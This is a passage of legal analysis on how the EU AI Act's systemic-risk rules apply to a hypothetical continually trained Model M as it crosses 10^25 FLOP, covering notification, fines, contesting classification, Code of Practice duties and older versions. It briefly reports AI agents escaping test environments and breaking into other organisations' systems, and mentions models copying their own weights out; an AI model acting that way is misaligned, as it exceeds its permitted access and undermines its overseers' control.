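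Budgets raise a similar difficulty because the provider can cut them. Suppose the approval of 1 February guarantees money only until the end of August and makes the rest depend on a review. The guaranteed training would take M to 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the provider could say it does not know whether M will go further. However, any company can cancel a pre-training run, and the Commission still expects notice before the run begins. A real prospect of cancellation should matter, for instance if the provider is about to replace M with another model, but a routine review clause should not, because every provider would then add one. If the provider later cuts the budget, it can tell the Commission that M will not cross the threshold.

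A provider might also avoid knowing by not measuring its training compute. This can help only with the earlier deadline, since the two weeks after the actual crossing run regardless of what the provider knows. Even for the earlier deadline the defence is weak because, as Erben and colleagues point out, every provider of a general-purpose model must already document its training compute, whether or not the model is near the threshold. M's provider would lack the figure only if it had already breached that duty.

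Suppose instead that the provider makes an honest mistake, and discovers in December that it underestimated M's pre-training compute by 5 percent. M then crossed the threshold at the start of September, and the notice is three months late. The provider should notify the Commission at once and explain the correction. It would have a good argument against a fine, because it did measure the compute and its error was well inside the margin that the Commission accepts.

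### When only an internal version has crossed

M's newest internal version is normally one five-hour update ahead of the released version, so the two cross the threshold within hours of each other. The gap can be much longer when releases are slower. Suppose that M's provider stops releasing updates on 30 September, when M's training compute is 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but continues training and plans to release the result on 1 December. The internal version crosses the threshold on about 11 October, and users still get a version that is below it for the next seven weeks.

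On the Commission's reading, the provider cannot wait until December to notify it, because the internal version is still M and its training compute counts toward the threshold. Because the release was planned, the provider knew in advance that M would cross the threshold, so its deadline may fall before October.

The provider could point to the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they come to market. To rely on this exclusion, it would have to treat the internal version as a separate model, contrary to the guidelines. Even a separate model might be covered. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that models used only inside a company may still fall under the Act. The question became pressing after OpenAI reported that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role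 in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that some lawyers think the research exemption covers this kind of testing.

If the provider abandons the internal version and only its staff learned anything from it, the extra compute no longer counts and M has not crossed the threshold. A provider that is undecided in October should still notify the Commission if it will probably release the version, and correct the notice if it doesn't.

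### If the provider stays silent

The Commission may designate a model as having systemic risk if the provider fails to report it. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 113* page shows that this power also covers models whose status was previously unknown, so the Commission does not have to prove that the provider hid anything. In the Commission's view, the extra duties apply from when the model crosses the threshold, not from designation, so a provider cannot postpone them by failing to notify.

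The Commission can learn of these models through its scientific panel, which it says has 60 independent experts, including specialists in measuring compute. Under *Article 90*, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which must give reasons, if it has reason to suspect that a model meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. After informing the AI Board, which represents the member states, the Commission can use its investigative powers to assess the matter.

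The panel would have trouble spotting M because outside checks are too coarse to show that a model has narrowly crossed the threshold. The AI Office is more likely to learn of it from an employee's tip. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models.

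The Commission can also formally request information, and a provider that ignores the request or answers it incorrectly risks a fine for that alone. Suppose M's provider tells the Commission in November that M stands at 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, when its own records show more than 10^25. That answer is a second breach, and it would be easier to prove than the date on which the provider first foresaw that M would cross the threshold.

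Article 101 permits fines only if the provider acted "intentionally or negligently". A provider that kept no usable records, despite the guidelines' instruction to monitor its compute, would probably count as negligent. It would have a stronger defence if it had kept good records and relied openly on the words "prior to deployment" in recital 111.

Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, excluding annexes. The provider can ask to see the documents the findings rely on. In urgent cases the Commission may order interim measures even before opening proceedings, and may keep a model off the market. Either step requires a risk of serious damage to health or safety, or another ground of public interest. A late notice alone would hardly meet that test.

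The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the day of the breach or, if the breach continues, from the day it ends. Requests for documents or for access to a model, invitations to a structured dialogue and the opening of proceedings each restart the five years, up to a total of ten. Any time that passes while a Commission decision is before the Court of Justice is added.

Failure to notify looks like a continuing breach, since the provider could end it any day by sending the notice. Suppose M's provider misses the October deadline and notifies on 1 March 2027. The Commission then has five years, until March 2032. A request for documents in March 2030 would extend this to March 2035, and further steps could extend it to March 2037. If missing the deadline were a single act, the first five years would end in October 2031.

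The same reasoning applies to the yearly plan approved in February 2026. The provider's deadline to notify passed almost six months before 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose fines. If the provider had still not notified the Commission by that date, the Commission could pursue the failure from then on. The provider could much more easily challenge a fine for the earlier months.

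A separate set of limitation rules was still in draft in October 2026. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes similar limitation periods for certain AI systems that the AI Office supervises directly, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If M's provider runs a chatbot based on M, the draft would govern proceedings about the chatbot, while the rules already in force govern proceedings about M's late notification.

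### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). Providers of systemic-risk models also had to answer questions about their extra duties.

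Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, concludes that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models are general-purpose and whether they carry systemic risk. On the day of the requests, M's training compute was about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Its provider could truthfully have replied that M was below the threshold, but a careful check would also have shown that M would cross it in less than two months. The reply would not have replaced the formal notice.

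The best-known cases involve AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments during the summer and broken into other organisations' systems. Constantin reports that both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

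The Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic that could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. The suspected failing is in how the companies assessed risk during internal research.

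None of the cases reported by 6 December 2026 concerns a late or missing notification. The AI Office prefers to settle problems in private compliance dialogues, so the lack of such cases is weak evidence of how many providers have notified on time. It also leaves a provider in M's position without a decision that shows how the Commission interprets "becomes known" when training has no planned end.

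## Contesting the classification, and the duties that begin at the crossing

Model M's provider can argue in its notice to the Commission that M does not belong in the systemic-risk class. The provider has a reasonable case, because M only just exceeds 10^25 FLOP and reached it years after the first models did. But the provider must carry out the duties of the class while the Commission considers the argument, and each later update changes the model the argument was about.

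### What the provider has to show

Under Article 52(2), a provider may present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The European Commission accepts that a provider may do this by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities, since the Act defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities. The Commission considers this approach appropriate when the compute-based presumption triggered the notice, as with M. The model's capabilities are compared with those of the most advanced models at the time of the notice.

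The burden of proof is on the provider. It should submit the model's benchmark results, or forecasts if training is not finished. The Commission also strongly advises the provider to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's size, training data and techniques, the tools it will use and how much text it can handle at once. In its assessment, the Commission considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. That word is in the guidelines but not in Article 52, so a provider could object that the Commission has set the bar too high.

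Safety measures do not qualify a model for an exemption. M's provider may have trained M to refuse dangerous requests and added filters, but the Commission considers that the risk remains and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing it. This seems right, because an exemption based on safeguards would free the provider from the duty to check that those safeguards work.

A provider could also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it poses no systemic risk. The guidelines give no example of this argument succeeding. The Act's definition of systemic risk refers partly to a model's reach, so the argument might be strongest for a capable model with very few users. M generates a trillion tokens a day, so its provider could not argue that its reach is small.

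Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision, hear its reply and give it access to the file. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

### How far Model M is behind the frontier

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP.

| Model | Estimated training compute | Multiple of M's total at the crossing |
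|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP (speculative) | 15 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP | 46 |

These figures are already old by October 2026. Poleg's *Frontier training compute* charts the highest estimate to date from Epoch's database, and that estimate was still growing exponentially in August 2026. If the estimate for Grok-3 is right, the largest model when M crosses the threshold has therefore used at least 46 times as much compute as M. Epoch AI separately projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

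M is also only slightly above the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the provider notifies the Commission on 26 October, M will be between 1 and 2 percent over it. Even if the notice is based on a full year of planned training, the reported total will be only 14 percent over.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how providers can meet their duties, and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers the duties for systemic-risk models. The independent experts who chaired its drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They warned that the threshold might soon cover many models that are not among the most advanced, and asked the Commission for a fast and reliable way to contest the presumption.

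But compute ratios can exaggerate the gap in ability. When Epoch estimated models' training compute from their benchmark scores, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly M's total at release, but Epoch's estimate from its scores was 1.5 × 10^25. A model below the threshold can therefore perform like one well above it. M might also have learnt from the outputs of a stronger model, and the Commission does not count that model's own training compute.

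Benchmark results should therefore count for more than the ratios. M's provider would have a good case if M trailed the leading models by a wide margin both on broad tests and on dangerous skills such as hacking, but a much weaker one if M trailed on most tests and came close to the leaders in hacking. The guidelines do not specify whether a model has to match the leaders across the board. Since the class exists to control serious risks, strength in one dangerous field should be enough to keep a model in the class.

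The word "exceptionally" is another difficulty. If M's argument also applies to dozens of other ageing or mid-sized models, M is hardly an exception, and the Commission may prefer to deal with them all by raising the threshold.

### Choosing when to argue

M falls further behind the leading models every month, so its provider would like to contest the classification as late as possible, but the notification deadline prevents this. A provider that approved a year of training in February 2026 has to notify the Commission that month, so its argument has to rely on forecasts and compare M with February's leading models.

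However, an early notice gives the Commission more time to decide before 11 October. If it accepts the arguments before then, the extra duties should never begin. A notice in mid-February leaves almost eight months, compared with six weeks for one on 31 August.

It is unclear whether a provider whose model entered the class by passing the compute threshold can contest the classification again later. Such a provider may present arguments "with its notification", and Article 52 mentions no later occasion. Under Article 52(5), in the European Commission's consolidated text, a provider with new reasons can request a reassessment after six months, but only if the Commission designated its model using the criteria in Annex XIII, such as the number of users. M's provider might have a much stronger case in late 2027, but no procedure expressly allows it to make that case then. The Commission could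 agree to look again, but a provider should put its full argument into the first notice.

### When an accepted argument stops being true

If the Commission accepts the arguments, M leaves the class. The provider must notify the Commission again if "a substantial change" occurs in any fact on which the decision rested, or if it learns that one will occur. It must also notify the Commission if it learns that the information it gave was substantially incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The Commission may then reverse its decision.

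For a model that has finished training, this condition is easy to meet. M's provider, by contrast, knows on the day of the decision that M's compute total will keep rising. Read strictly, the condition could require a new notice almost at once. The guidelines do not define "substantial", and neither compute nor benchmark scores alone give a satisfactory test:

- A rise in compute may mean little. M could gain 10 percent in a few months and learn mostly new product names.
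- A small amount of targeted training can sharply improve one skill, as the experiments with mathematics problems showed, while barely changing the total.
- M can improve and still fall further behind, because the comparison is with the most advanced models. If the decision rested on the size of the gap, a better M with a wider gap has arguably not changed in the relevant way.

The Commission could solve much of this by writing limits into the acceptance decision. It might accept the provider's arguments only while M stays below 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and below stated scores on a set of tests. At its present pace, M would reach the compute limit in August 2027, though a test score could trigger a new notice sooner. The provider would avoid the formal duties but would still need to run the tests regularly. The guidelines neither provide for such limits nor rule them out.

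An accepted argument about capabilities also does not prevent the Commission from designating M later because of its many users.

The guidelines are less clear about what follows a reversal. They say the model then "becomes" a systemic-risk model, which suggests that the duties begin again at that point. This would be fair if M had improved, but if the provider had misled the Commission from the start, the Commission could reasonably argue that the duties had applied since the crossing.

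### The duties start without a decision

As the Commission reads the Act, the extra duties start when a model meets the condition for high-impact capabilities. M's provider therefore has them from about 11 October 2026, whether it notified in February, notifies on 26 October or never notifies. The only exception is a model designated under Annex XIII, for which the duties start when the Commission informs the provider.

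Presenting arguments against the classification does not suspend it or the duties that come with it. If M's provider notifies on 26 October and the Commission accepts its arguments on 25 January 2027, the duties apply for about three and a half months. On this view, a provider that hid a serious incident in November would still have broken the law, even though M left the class in January.

If a provider rebuts the presumption that a model above the threshold has high-impact capabilities, the Commission ends the duties only from the day it informs the provider. The provider has a good objection: the model presumably never had those capabilities, so it never met the condition and the duties never existed. Article 52(2) gives this objection some support, because it says that such a model "should not be classified" as posing systemic risk. But the Commission's approach stops providers who are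 confident of their arguments from ignoring the duties while they wait. Until a court decides the point, relying on the objection would be risky.

### What the provider has to do

The Act states the extra duties only briefly, and the Code supplies most of the detail.

Providers that sign the Code can use it to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission may count their commitments in their favour when it sets a fine. Other providers have to show that their own measures are adequate, for instance by comparing them with the Code, and can expect more requests for information. According to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI policy research centre GovAI, the Code also informs how the Commission judges these alternative measures. M's provider therefore needs to understand the Code whether or not it signs.

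Evaluators have to draw out the full range of the model's abilities, using methods at least as good as those available to people who might misuse it. They also test whether its safeguards hold up under attack. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. On that schedule, if M's evaluators begin on Monday 12 October, they finish on 6 November at the earliest. By then the provider could have released about 125 more updates, so the version they tested would no longer be in use. Independent outside evaluators must normally test the model too, unless the provider searched early and found nobody qualified.

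**Risk assessment and mitigation.** Every signatory has to examine four risks: loss of human control over the model, large cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It must also look for other systemic risks specific to its model. It estimates how likely and how severe each harm is, compares the result with limits it has set in advance, and adds safeguards if the risk is too high. The limits must include a safety margin that allows for, among other things, improvements in the model after the assessment, so the margin has to be wider for a model that trains every day.

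Under the Code, the deadline for a provider's first incident report depends on the harm and runs from the day the provider learns that its model was involved. The deadline is two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Until the incident is resolved, the provider sends an update at least every four weeks.

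An incident may happen before the crossing but be discovered after it. For example, M might contribute to a cybersecurity breach on 5 October, when it is outside the class, and its provider might find out on the 15th, when M is inside it. The Code does not address this case. Reporting by 20 October is safer, since the deadline depends on the date of discovery. The provider also needs logs from before the crossing, because without them it may lose the details of an incident.

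Even for the largest developers, it is unclear which incidents must be reported. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the Act but that future ones may not be.

The provider's cybersecurity duty is to protect the weights from outside attackers and insiders. The Code's measures include encryption, background checks, and a register of every device and location that stores the weights. M's register would need to cover a new set of weights every five hours. But signatories need not apply these measures to a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. M may well qualify for this exemption, and the benchmark results showing this would also support its provider's argument for removing M from the class.

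**Documentation.** Signatories keep detailed descriptions of the model's architecture, evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years after its release. Most of this adds to records M's provider already has because it provides a general-purpose model.

### If Model M is open source

Documentation duties increase much more for a provider that publishes its model under a free and open-source licence. Below the threshold, the provider does not need to prepare technical documentation for regulators or information for companies that build on the model. If it is based outside the EU, it also does not need a representative in the EU. It loses all three exemptions when the model joins the systemic-risk class. Both before and after that change, it must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

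If M were open source, its provider would therefore have to document in October a pre-training run that ended in February. Staff who remember the details may have left, and nobody had a duty to write them down for the AI Office. Under the transparency chapter of the European Commission's Code, signatories also commit to keeping this documentation up to date. The Act also requires a provider from outside the EU to appoint its representative before placing the model on the market, which is odd here because M has already been on the market for seven months.

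The provider may have lost its exemptions even earlier because of continual training. The Commission treats a model as monetised if people must hand over personal data to use it, unless the provider processes the data purely for the model's security. If M had been available only through a free service that collected users' conversations for training, it would probably never have qualified as open source. If anyone could download the weights without handing over personal data, and the training data came from a separate, optional service, the exemptions could last until M crossed the threshold.

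### Deadlines set by a release that has already happened

The Code's timetable is designed for providers that know before release that their model will be in the class. A signatory first writes a safety framework, a general plan for assessing and controlling risks. It then assesses the particular model and sends the AI Office a model report explaining why the risks are acceptable. For M, most of the dates have passed before the duties begin.

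| Step under the Code | Deadline | Date for M | On 11 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the safety framework | Two weeks before release | 15 February 2026 | Passed |
| Confirm the safety framework | Four weeks after notice | 23 November 2026, for a notice on 26 October | Still ahead |
| Complete a full risk assessment | Before release | 1 March 2026 | Passed |
| Send the model report | By release | 1 March 2026 | Passed |
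| Send a delayed model report | Up to 15 business days later | 20 March 2026 | Passed |
| Review the framework | Twelve months after release | 1 March 2027 | Still ahead |

A signatory must meet both deadlines for the framework, so it normally has to finish by the earlier one. If M's provider had notified the Commission on 15 February based on its yearly plan, it would have needed a finished framework that same day.

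M's provider has not broken these commitments merely because the dates have passed. The Code defines "model" as a general-purpose model with systemic risk, and M was not one in March, so the deadlines did not yet apply. The Code therefore sets no date for M's first full assessment or first report. Only the four-week limit for the framework can still be applied as written.

That limit covers only the framework, and the underlying legal duties start at the crossing, so reading it as a general grace period would be generous to M's provider. A better solution is to treat the crossing like a release, so that the provider completes the assessment and the report before users receive the version that passes 10^25 FLOP. The Code supports this indirectly, since it must be interpreted to serve its purpose of controlling systemic risk, and it requires a new assessment before the release of any change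 that undermines the old one.

M's provider can meet such a deadline because it foresees the crossing. If the evaluators start on 31 August, they can finish 20 business days of testing on 25 September, leaving about two weeks for the report. If they wait until 12 October, even the Code's 15-day extension, applied by analogy, would end on 30 October, a week before they finished testing.

A provider that discovers the crossing late, after correcting an error in its compute records, cannot do any of this in advance. It could immediately send the AI Office an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable, and agree on a date for submitting the rest. The Commission has promised particular consideration to companies that had no systemic-risk model on the market before August 2025, but mainly to help them release new models on time, and M has already been released.

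### Assessing a model that changes every five hours

After the first report, a signatory must update it when something materially undermines the reasons for accepting the risks. The European Commission's Code lists further post-training, new tools and more computation per answer as possible causes. If the signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a new full assessment and update the report before releasing the change.

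A full assessment takes weeks, so M's five-hour updates can continue only if nearly all of them are immaterial. Individually they probably are, but their combined effect over several months may be material, and the Code has no rule for adding them up.

It does, however, contain the parts of a workable system. The framework must specify points at which the provider runs lighter tests, which it may define by time or by training compute. The model report describes how the provider intends to develop the model over the next six months and what would invalidate the report's conclusions. M's provider could use these to set limits in advance. After assessing the October version in full, it could state that the risks remain acceptable while M's scores in hacking and biology stay below certain levels. It would test every update automatically and hold back any that exceeded those levels until it had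 completed a new assessment.

This resembles the Act's rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. It would catch gradual gains in the skills the tests cover, but it could easily miss a change in behavior like the one Cursor found in Composer. The provider would therefore still need to monitor how M behaves in use.

Under the Code, a signatory can avoid some work, including outside evaluation and six-monthly reports, if its model is no riskier than a "safe reference model". The reference model must itself have gone through the full assessment, unless it was released before the Code. M's release version cannot serve as the reference because nobody has assessed it in that way. Once the provider has assessed and reported on the October version, it can compare later versions with that one. A version that qualified only by comparison should not become the next reference, because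 a long series of small increases in risk could then go unnoticed.

If M is among its provider's most capable models and keeps changing, the provider must normally send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months. A first report on 11 October makes the next one due by 11 April 2027, by which time M will have had another 1.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training.

The AI Office may find it hard to check what happens between reports. GovAI finds limited visibility into how providers monitor and respond to new biological risks after deployment, and notes that providers' test methods and reports are hard to compare. With M, the office would also have to trust the provider to decide, several times a day, that an update was too small to matter.

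### Whether the service can continue during the first assessment

If the assessment is not ready by 11 October, the provider has to decide whether to keep M online. The Code's wording supports taking it offline. Signatories commit to continue developing a model, offering it or using it only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable, and M's provider has not determined this. It also had at least six weeks' warning. If it could keep M online without finishing the assessment, a provider that delayed its assessment would be better off than one that did the work before releasing a new model.

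Nothing in Chapter V of the Act makes a general-purpose model's place on the market depend on prior approval, and the European Commission has to use its powers if it wants the provider to restrict or withdraw a model. High-risk AI systems, by contrast, must meet the requirements before they reach the market, as the Commission explains in its answers to common questions. Lawmakers could have written a similar condition for models that cross the threshold while in use, but they did not.

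Proportionality is also a reason to keep M available. M on 12 October is almost the same model that people were lawfully using on the 10th, and a sudden shutdown could harm businesses that depend on it. Under the Code, measures should be proportionate to the risk. But M's similarity to the previous version does not show that it is safe, since no one had to assess that version for systemic risk either.

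The better view is that the Act does not require an automatic shutdown, but a provider that has signed the Code needs at least a provisional decision, based on real tests, that the risks are acceptable. It could keep the current version running, stop releasing updates and complete lighter tests within days, while restricting any function that looks dangerous. If the tests raised serious concerns, it would have to withdraw M or limit access until it had fixed the problem. Pausing updates lets the evaluators test the version people actually use, though it does not take M out of the class. A provider that kept releasing new versions during the assessment would have a much weaker defence, because it would be choosing to add untested changes.

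## What the crossing means for versions released earlier

When Model M crosses the threshold on about 11 October 2026, its provider may still be running versions that took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. Some business customers want a fixed version, because a tool they have tested on one set of weights may behave differently on the next. Suppose M's provider therefore keeps the 1 March release version (7.8 × 10^24 FLOP) available under a separate name. It also offered the 1 June version (8.7 × 10^24 FLOP) this way until 31 August. Everyone not using the March version gets the newest weights.

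The provider may object that applying the systemic-risk rules to the March version is retroactive. This objection could mean that the crossing makes past conduct unlawful, creates new duties for old versions, or forces the provider to reconstruct facts nobody had to record at the time.

### Three meanings of "retroactive"

The crossing does not make past conduct unlawful. The European Commission applies the extra duties from the moment a model meets the condition for the class, and M did not meet it before October. The Commission therefore could not later fine the provider for offering an unassessed version in June.

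The rules already applied when the model crossed the threshold and when the notice was due, even if the provider discovered the crossing or the Commission acted months later.

The Commission interprets older versions as part of the same model. If they are, crossing the threshold gives the provider new duties for those versions, which apply to what it does from 11 October onwards.

Providers of general-purpose models must normally document training and testing from release, so M's provider should already have those records and have little to reconstruct. An open-source provider may not have them, since it loses its exemption only at the crossing. The systemic-risk tier also requires evaluations that nobody ran in March, but the provider can run them now if it has kept the old weights.

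| Question | March version, still offered | June version, withdrawn | Version of 11 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did offering it before the crossing breach the systemic-risk duties? | No | No | Not offered before |
| Do the duties reach it after the crossing? | Yes | Mainly for stored weights and incidents | Yes |
| Must the provider establish past facts? | Yes, about its training and safeguards | Mostly if an incident comes to light | Yes, because it inherits the earlier training |

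### Completed and continuing situations

EU courts generally do not apply a new law to events that ended before it took effect, because the principle of legal certainty requires that people be able to know the law when they act. A regulation has retroactive effect only if it is sufficiently clear that lawmakers intended it. The Court of Justice distinguishes retroactive effect from applying a new rule to the future effects of a situation that has not ended.

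*Land Nordrhein-Westfalen v Pokrzeptowicz-Meyer* (2002) concerned a fixed-term employment contract that was still running when a new rule took effect. The Court held that applying the rule to the rest of the contract was not retroactive. It cited an earlier case in which Austria had to apply the EU's ban on nationality discrimination from the day it joined, including to the future effects of situations that began earlier.

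In *Commission v Moravia Gas Storage* (2015), the Court stated the general principle that a new rule does not apply to situations that "have arisen and become definitive under the old law", but does apply to their future effects. The Commission had ordered the Czech authorities to withdraw an exemption for a planned underground gas store. *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2014), from the same case, also covers pending procedures, to which new procedural rules can apply immediately. By that logic, the Commission could use its August 2026 procedural rules to pursue a notice that was due in February.

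A situation can remain open for a long time. In 2002 the Commission ordered Italy to recover state aid, including aid paid to the company A2A, and Italy later passed a law that charged compound interest on the repayment. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the law was not retroactive, because Italy had neither recovered the aid nor set out the debt in a tax assessment when the law took effect. By analogy, the situation of a version released in March is still open in November if people are still using that version.

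M's case is easier than any of these because the 10^25 threshold already applied when M's pre-training began, and only M's compute total has changed since. A company that hires staff until it passes a legal size limit is in much the same position.

The cases would matter more directly if the Commission lowered the threshold. Suppose it lowered the threshold to 9 × 10^24 FLOP from 1 September 2026, when M's training compute was about 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP. M and all its versions still in use would enter the class that day, but the class's obligations would not apply to its provider for the summer before.

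The same distinction limits fines. The European Commission's power to impose them began on 2 August 2026, and it says it will fine providers that are "not fully compliant" on that date. This applies the new power to continuing breaches.

### Versions still in service

Under the Act, the classification and the duties apply to the model. Article 51 refers to "a general-purpose AI model", and recital 114 calls for appropriate measures "along the entire model's lifecycle". The European Commission says that different stages of a model's development are not different models. The March version is an early stage of M that is still on sale, so the provider must assess and reduce that version's risks for as long as it stays on sale.

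The compute total is a poor guide to which version needs more attention. Suppose that in July the provider trains M to refuse requests for a certain kind of malicious code. The March version lacks that training. It is probably less capable than the October version, but it may help an attacker more. If evaluators test only the October version, they will miss this.

The provider does not have to test both versions equally thoroughly, since the European Commission asks for measures that are proportionate to the risk. Results from the October version will usually give a rough upper limit on what the March version can do, though later training may have erased a skill that the March version still has. The provider could sensibly run a full assessment of the October version and a shorter set of capability tests on the March version, and check the March version's safeguards separately. It could also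 put the same external filters on both versions without changing the weights.

The Commission's reading is harshest if the provider withdraws the newer versions and offers only the March version. M then stays in the systemic-risk class although no version in use took more than 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The Act does not expressly provide for removing a model that joined the class by crossing the threshold. The provider could argue that M should leave the class because systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities and, if only later training gave M such capabilities, nobody can use a version that has them. That argument deserves consideration, at least if the provider has also stopped developing the newer versions.

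### Judging each version by its own compute

The rival view is that the March version never joins the class. Article 51(2) counts the computation used to train a model, and M's further training from April to October did not change the March weights. A customer who uses the March version on 12 October gets the same software as on 10 October. It seems odd for the law to treat that software differently because the provider trained another copy.

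The threshold is also harder to avoid under this view than under a rule that resets the count whenever an update creates a new model. Each version's count includes all the compute used to produce its weights, so the October version is above the threshold on either view. The two views differ only about versions below the threshold.

Even so, judging versions separately would let a provider stop public releases at 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, continue training internally and use the stronger internal version to teach an older public one. The broad lifecycle prevents this. The Commission does not count the compute used to train a teacher model. M's March version is 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP short of the threshold, and each token the internal version writes for it takes about 8 × 10^11 FLOP, two operations per parameter to generate and six to train on. The provider could therefore train the March version on about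 2.7 trillion of these tokens before it crossed the threshold.

A provider could also offer its riskiest functions only on an old version, where it would have no duty to assess them for systemic risk. After an incident, it could dispute which version was responsible. That might be hard to settle if the service changes its weights every five hours and keeps some older versions in use.

The April 2025 draft of the guidelines, the AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, took a position between the two views. Under it, M's March and October versions would have counted as the same model. But if later training had produced a distinct model before the crossing, the earliest versions would have belonged to a predecessor that never crossed the threshold, and the systemic-risk duties would not have applied to them.

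The broad reading of "lifecycle" fits the text better, mainly because the Act regulates models and its classification rule never mentions versions. The rival reading is more persuasive about how much work each version requires. If the provider can show that the March version is weak and well protected, a short assessment should be enough.

### Withdrawn versions

By 11 October, the June version has been unavailable for almost six weeks. The provider has no current use of it to monitor and nothing to gain from a full evaluation. But M as a whole is still on the market, and the duties that do not depend on the June version's availability still apply.

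Most importantly, if the provider has kept the June weights, it must secure them as part of M. Anyone who stole them would have a model trained with 87 percent of the compute used for the version that crossed the threshold. If M qualifies for the Code's security exemption for less capable models, the June weights do too.

Deleting the weights would remove this risk but could hinder investigations of harm reported later. Suppose a hospital reports in November that advice M gave in July contributed to a patient's death. Without the June weights, the provider could not reproduce the behaviour or check whether later versions share it. Keeping one encrypted copy offline seems better than deleting the weights or leaving them on ordinary servers.

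On the Commission's reading, a model's lifecycle lasts through development, market availability and use, so M's lifecycle ends if the provider withdraws every version on 30 November and stops developing it. The provider then has no continuing risk from its own service to assess. Withdrawal does not remove its responsibility for any obligation it failed to meet between 11 October and 30 November.

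### Downloaded weights

The provider has far fewer options if it published the March weights for anyone to download. It can take down its own copy and ask hosting platforms to do the same, but it cannot erase copies on other people's computers. If it used a free and open-source licence that meets the Act's conditions, it also gave recipients the right to use, modify and pass on the weights.

Article 55 still covers downloaded copies of M, because it requires providers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, its placing on the market or its use, and people who run a copy are using the model. The European Commission lists recalling a model from the market among the measures it may request. Recalling M could stop the provider from distributing it further but could not undo past downloads.

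EU lawmakers have recognised a similar limit elsewhere. In the Digital Omnibus, they banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, unless suitable safeguards are in place. According to a recital, if users circumvent a safeguard, the provider should take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, with open-source releases as an example. The recital does not govern general-purpose models, but the same approach suits them. The Act should not require providers to do the impossible, but a provider that cannot recall its weights can still take other useful measures.

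M's provider should assess the risk from the copies already in circulation, including the risk that someone has trained away their safeguards. It can warn users about known faults, publish a safer version and tell companies that build on M how to limit the danger. Its most important decision is whether to publish the newest version's weights, which are still unpublished on 11 October. Publishing them before the assessment is complete would be irreversible.

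Under the rival view, the provider would have no systemic-risk duties for the downloaded March copies. The practical difference is fairly small, because the provider can do little about those copies under either view. It would matter most for incidents, since under the rival view the provider would not have to report harm caused by a downloaded copy.

### Incidents before the crossing

The duty to track and report serious incidents begins at the same time as the other systemic-risk duties. The European Commission says the AI Office considers this duty to cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights or a model copying its own weights out of the provider's systems. The duty also covers malfunctions that lead only indirectly to the harms listed in the Act.

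Neither the Act nor the guidelines specify how to handle incidents that happened before a model was in the class. The Court's distinction between completed and continuing situations provides a workable answer.

| Incident involving M | State on 11 October | Reasonable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| A fault caused serious property damage in May, and the provider fixed it in June | Completed and known | No report due, but the provider uses the facts in its risk assessment |
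| The provider found a serious security breach on 20 September and has not contained it | Continuing | Report it after the crossing |
| Thieves copied the weights in June, and the provider noticed at once | Theft completed, but the thieves still have the weights | Tell the AI Office, and treat any later misuse as a new incident |
| A downloaded March copy contributes to serious harm in December | Not yet happened | Report it, because the copy is still M |

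If M had already been in the class, the Code's five-day deadline for the breach found on 20 September would have ended on 25 September. A new five-day deadline starting at the crossing would end on 16 October. The Code does not provide for a new deadline, but starting one would avoid treating the provider as late on the day its duty begins.

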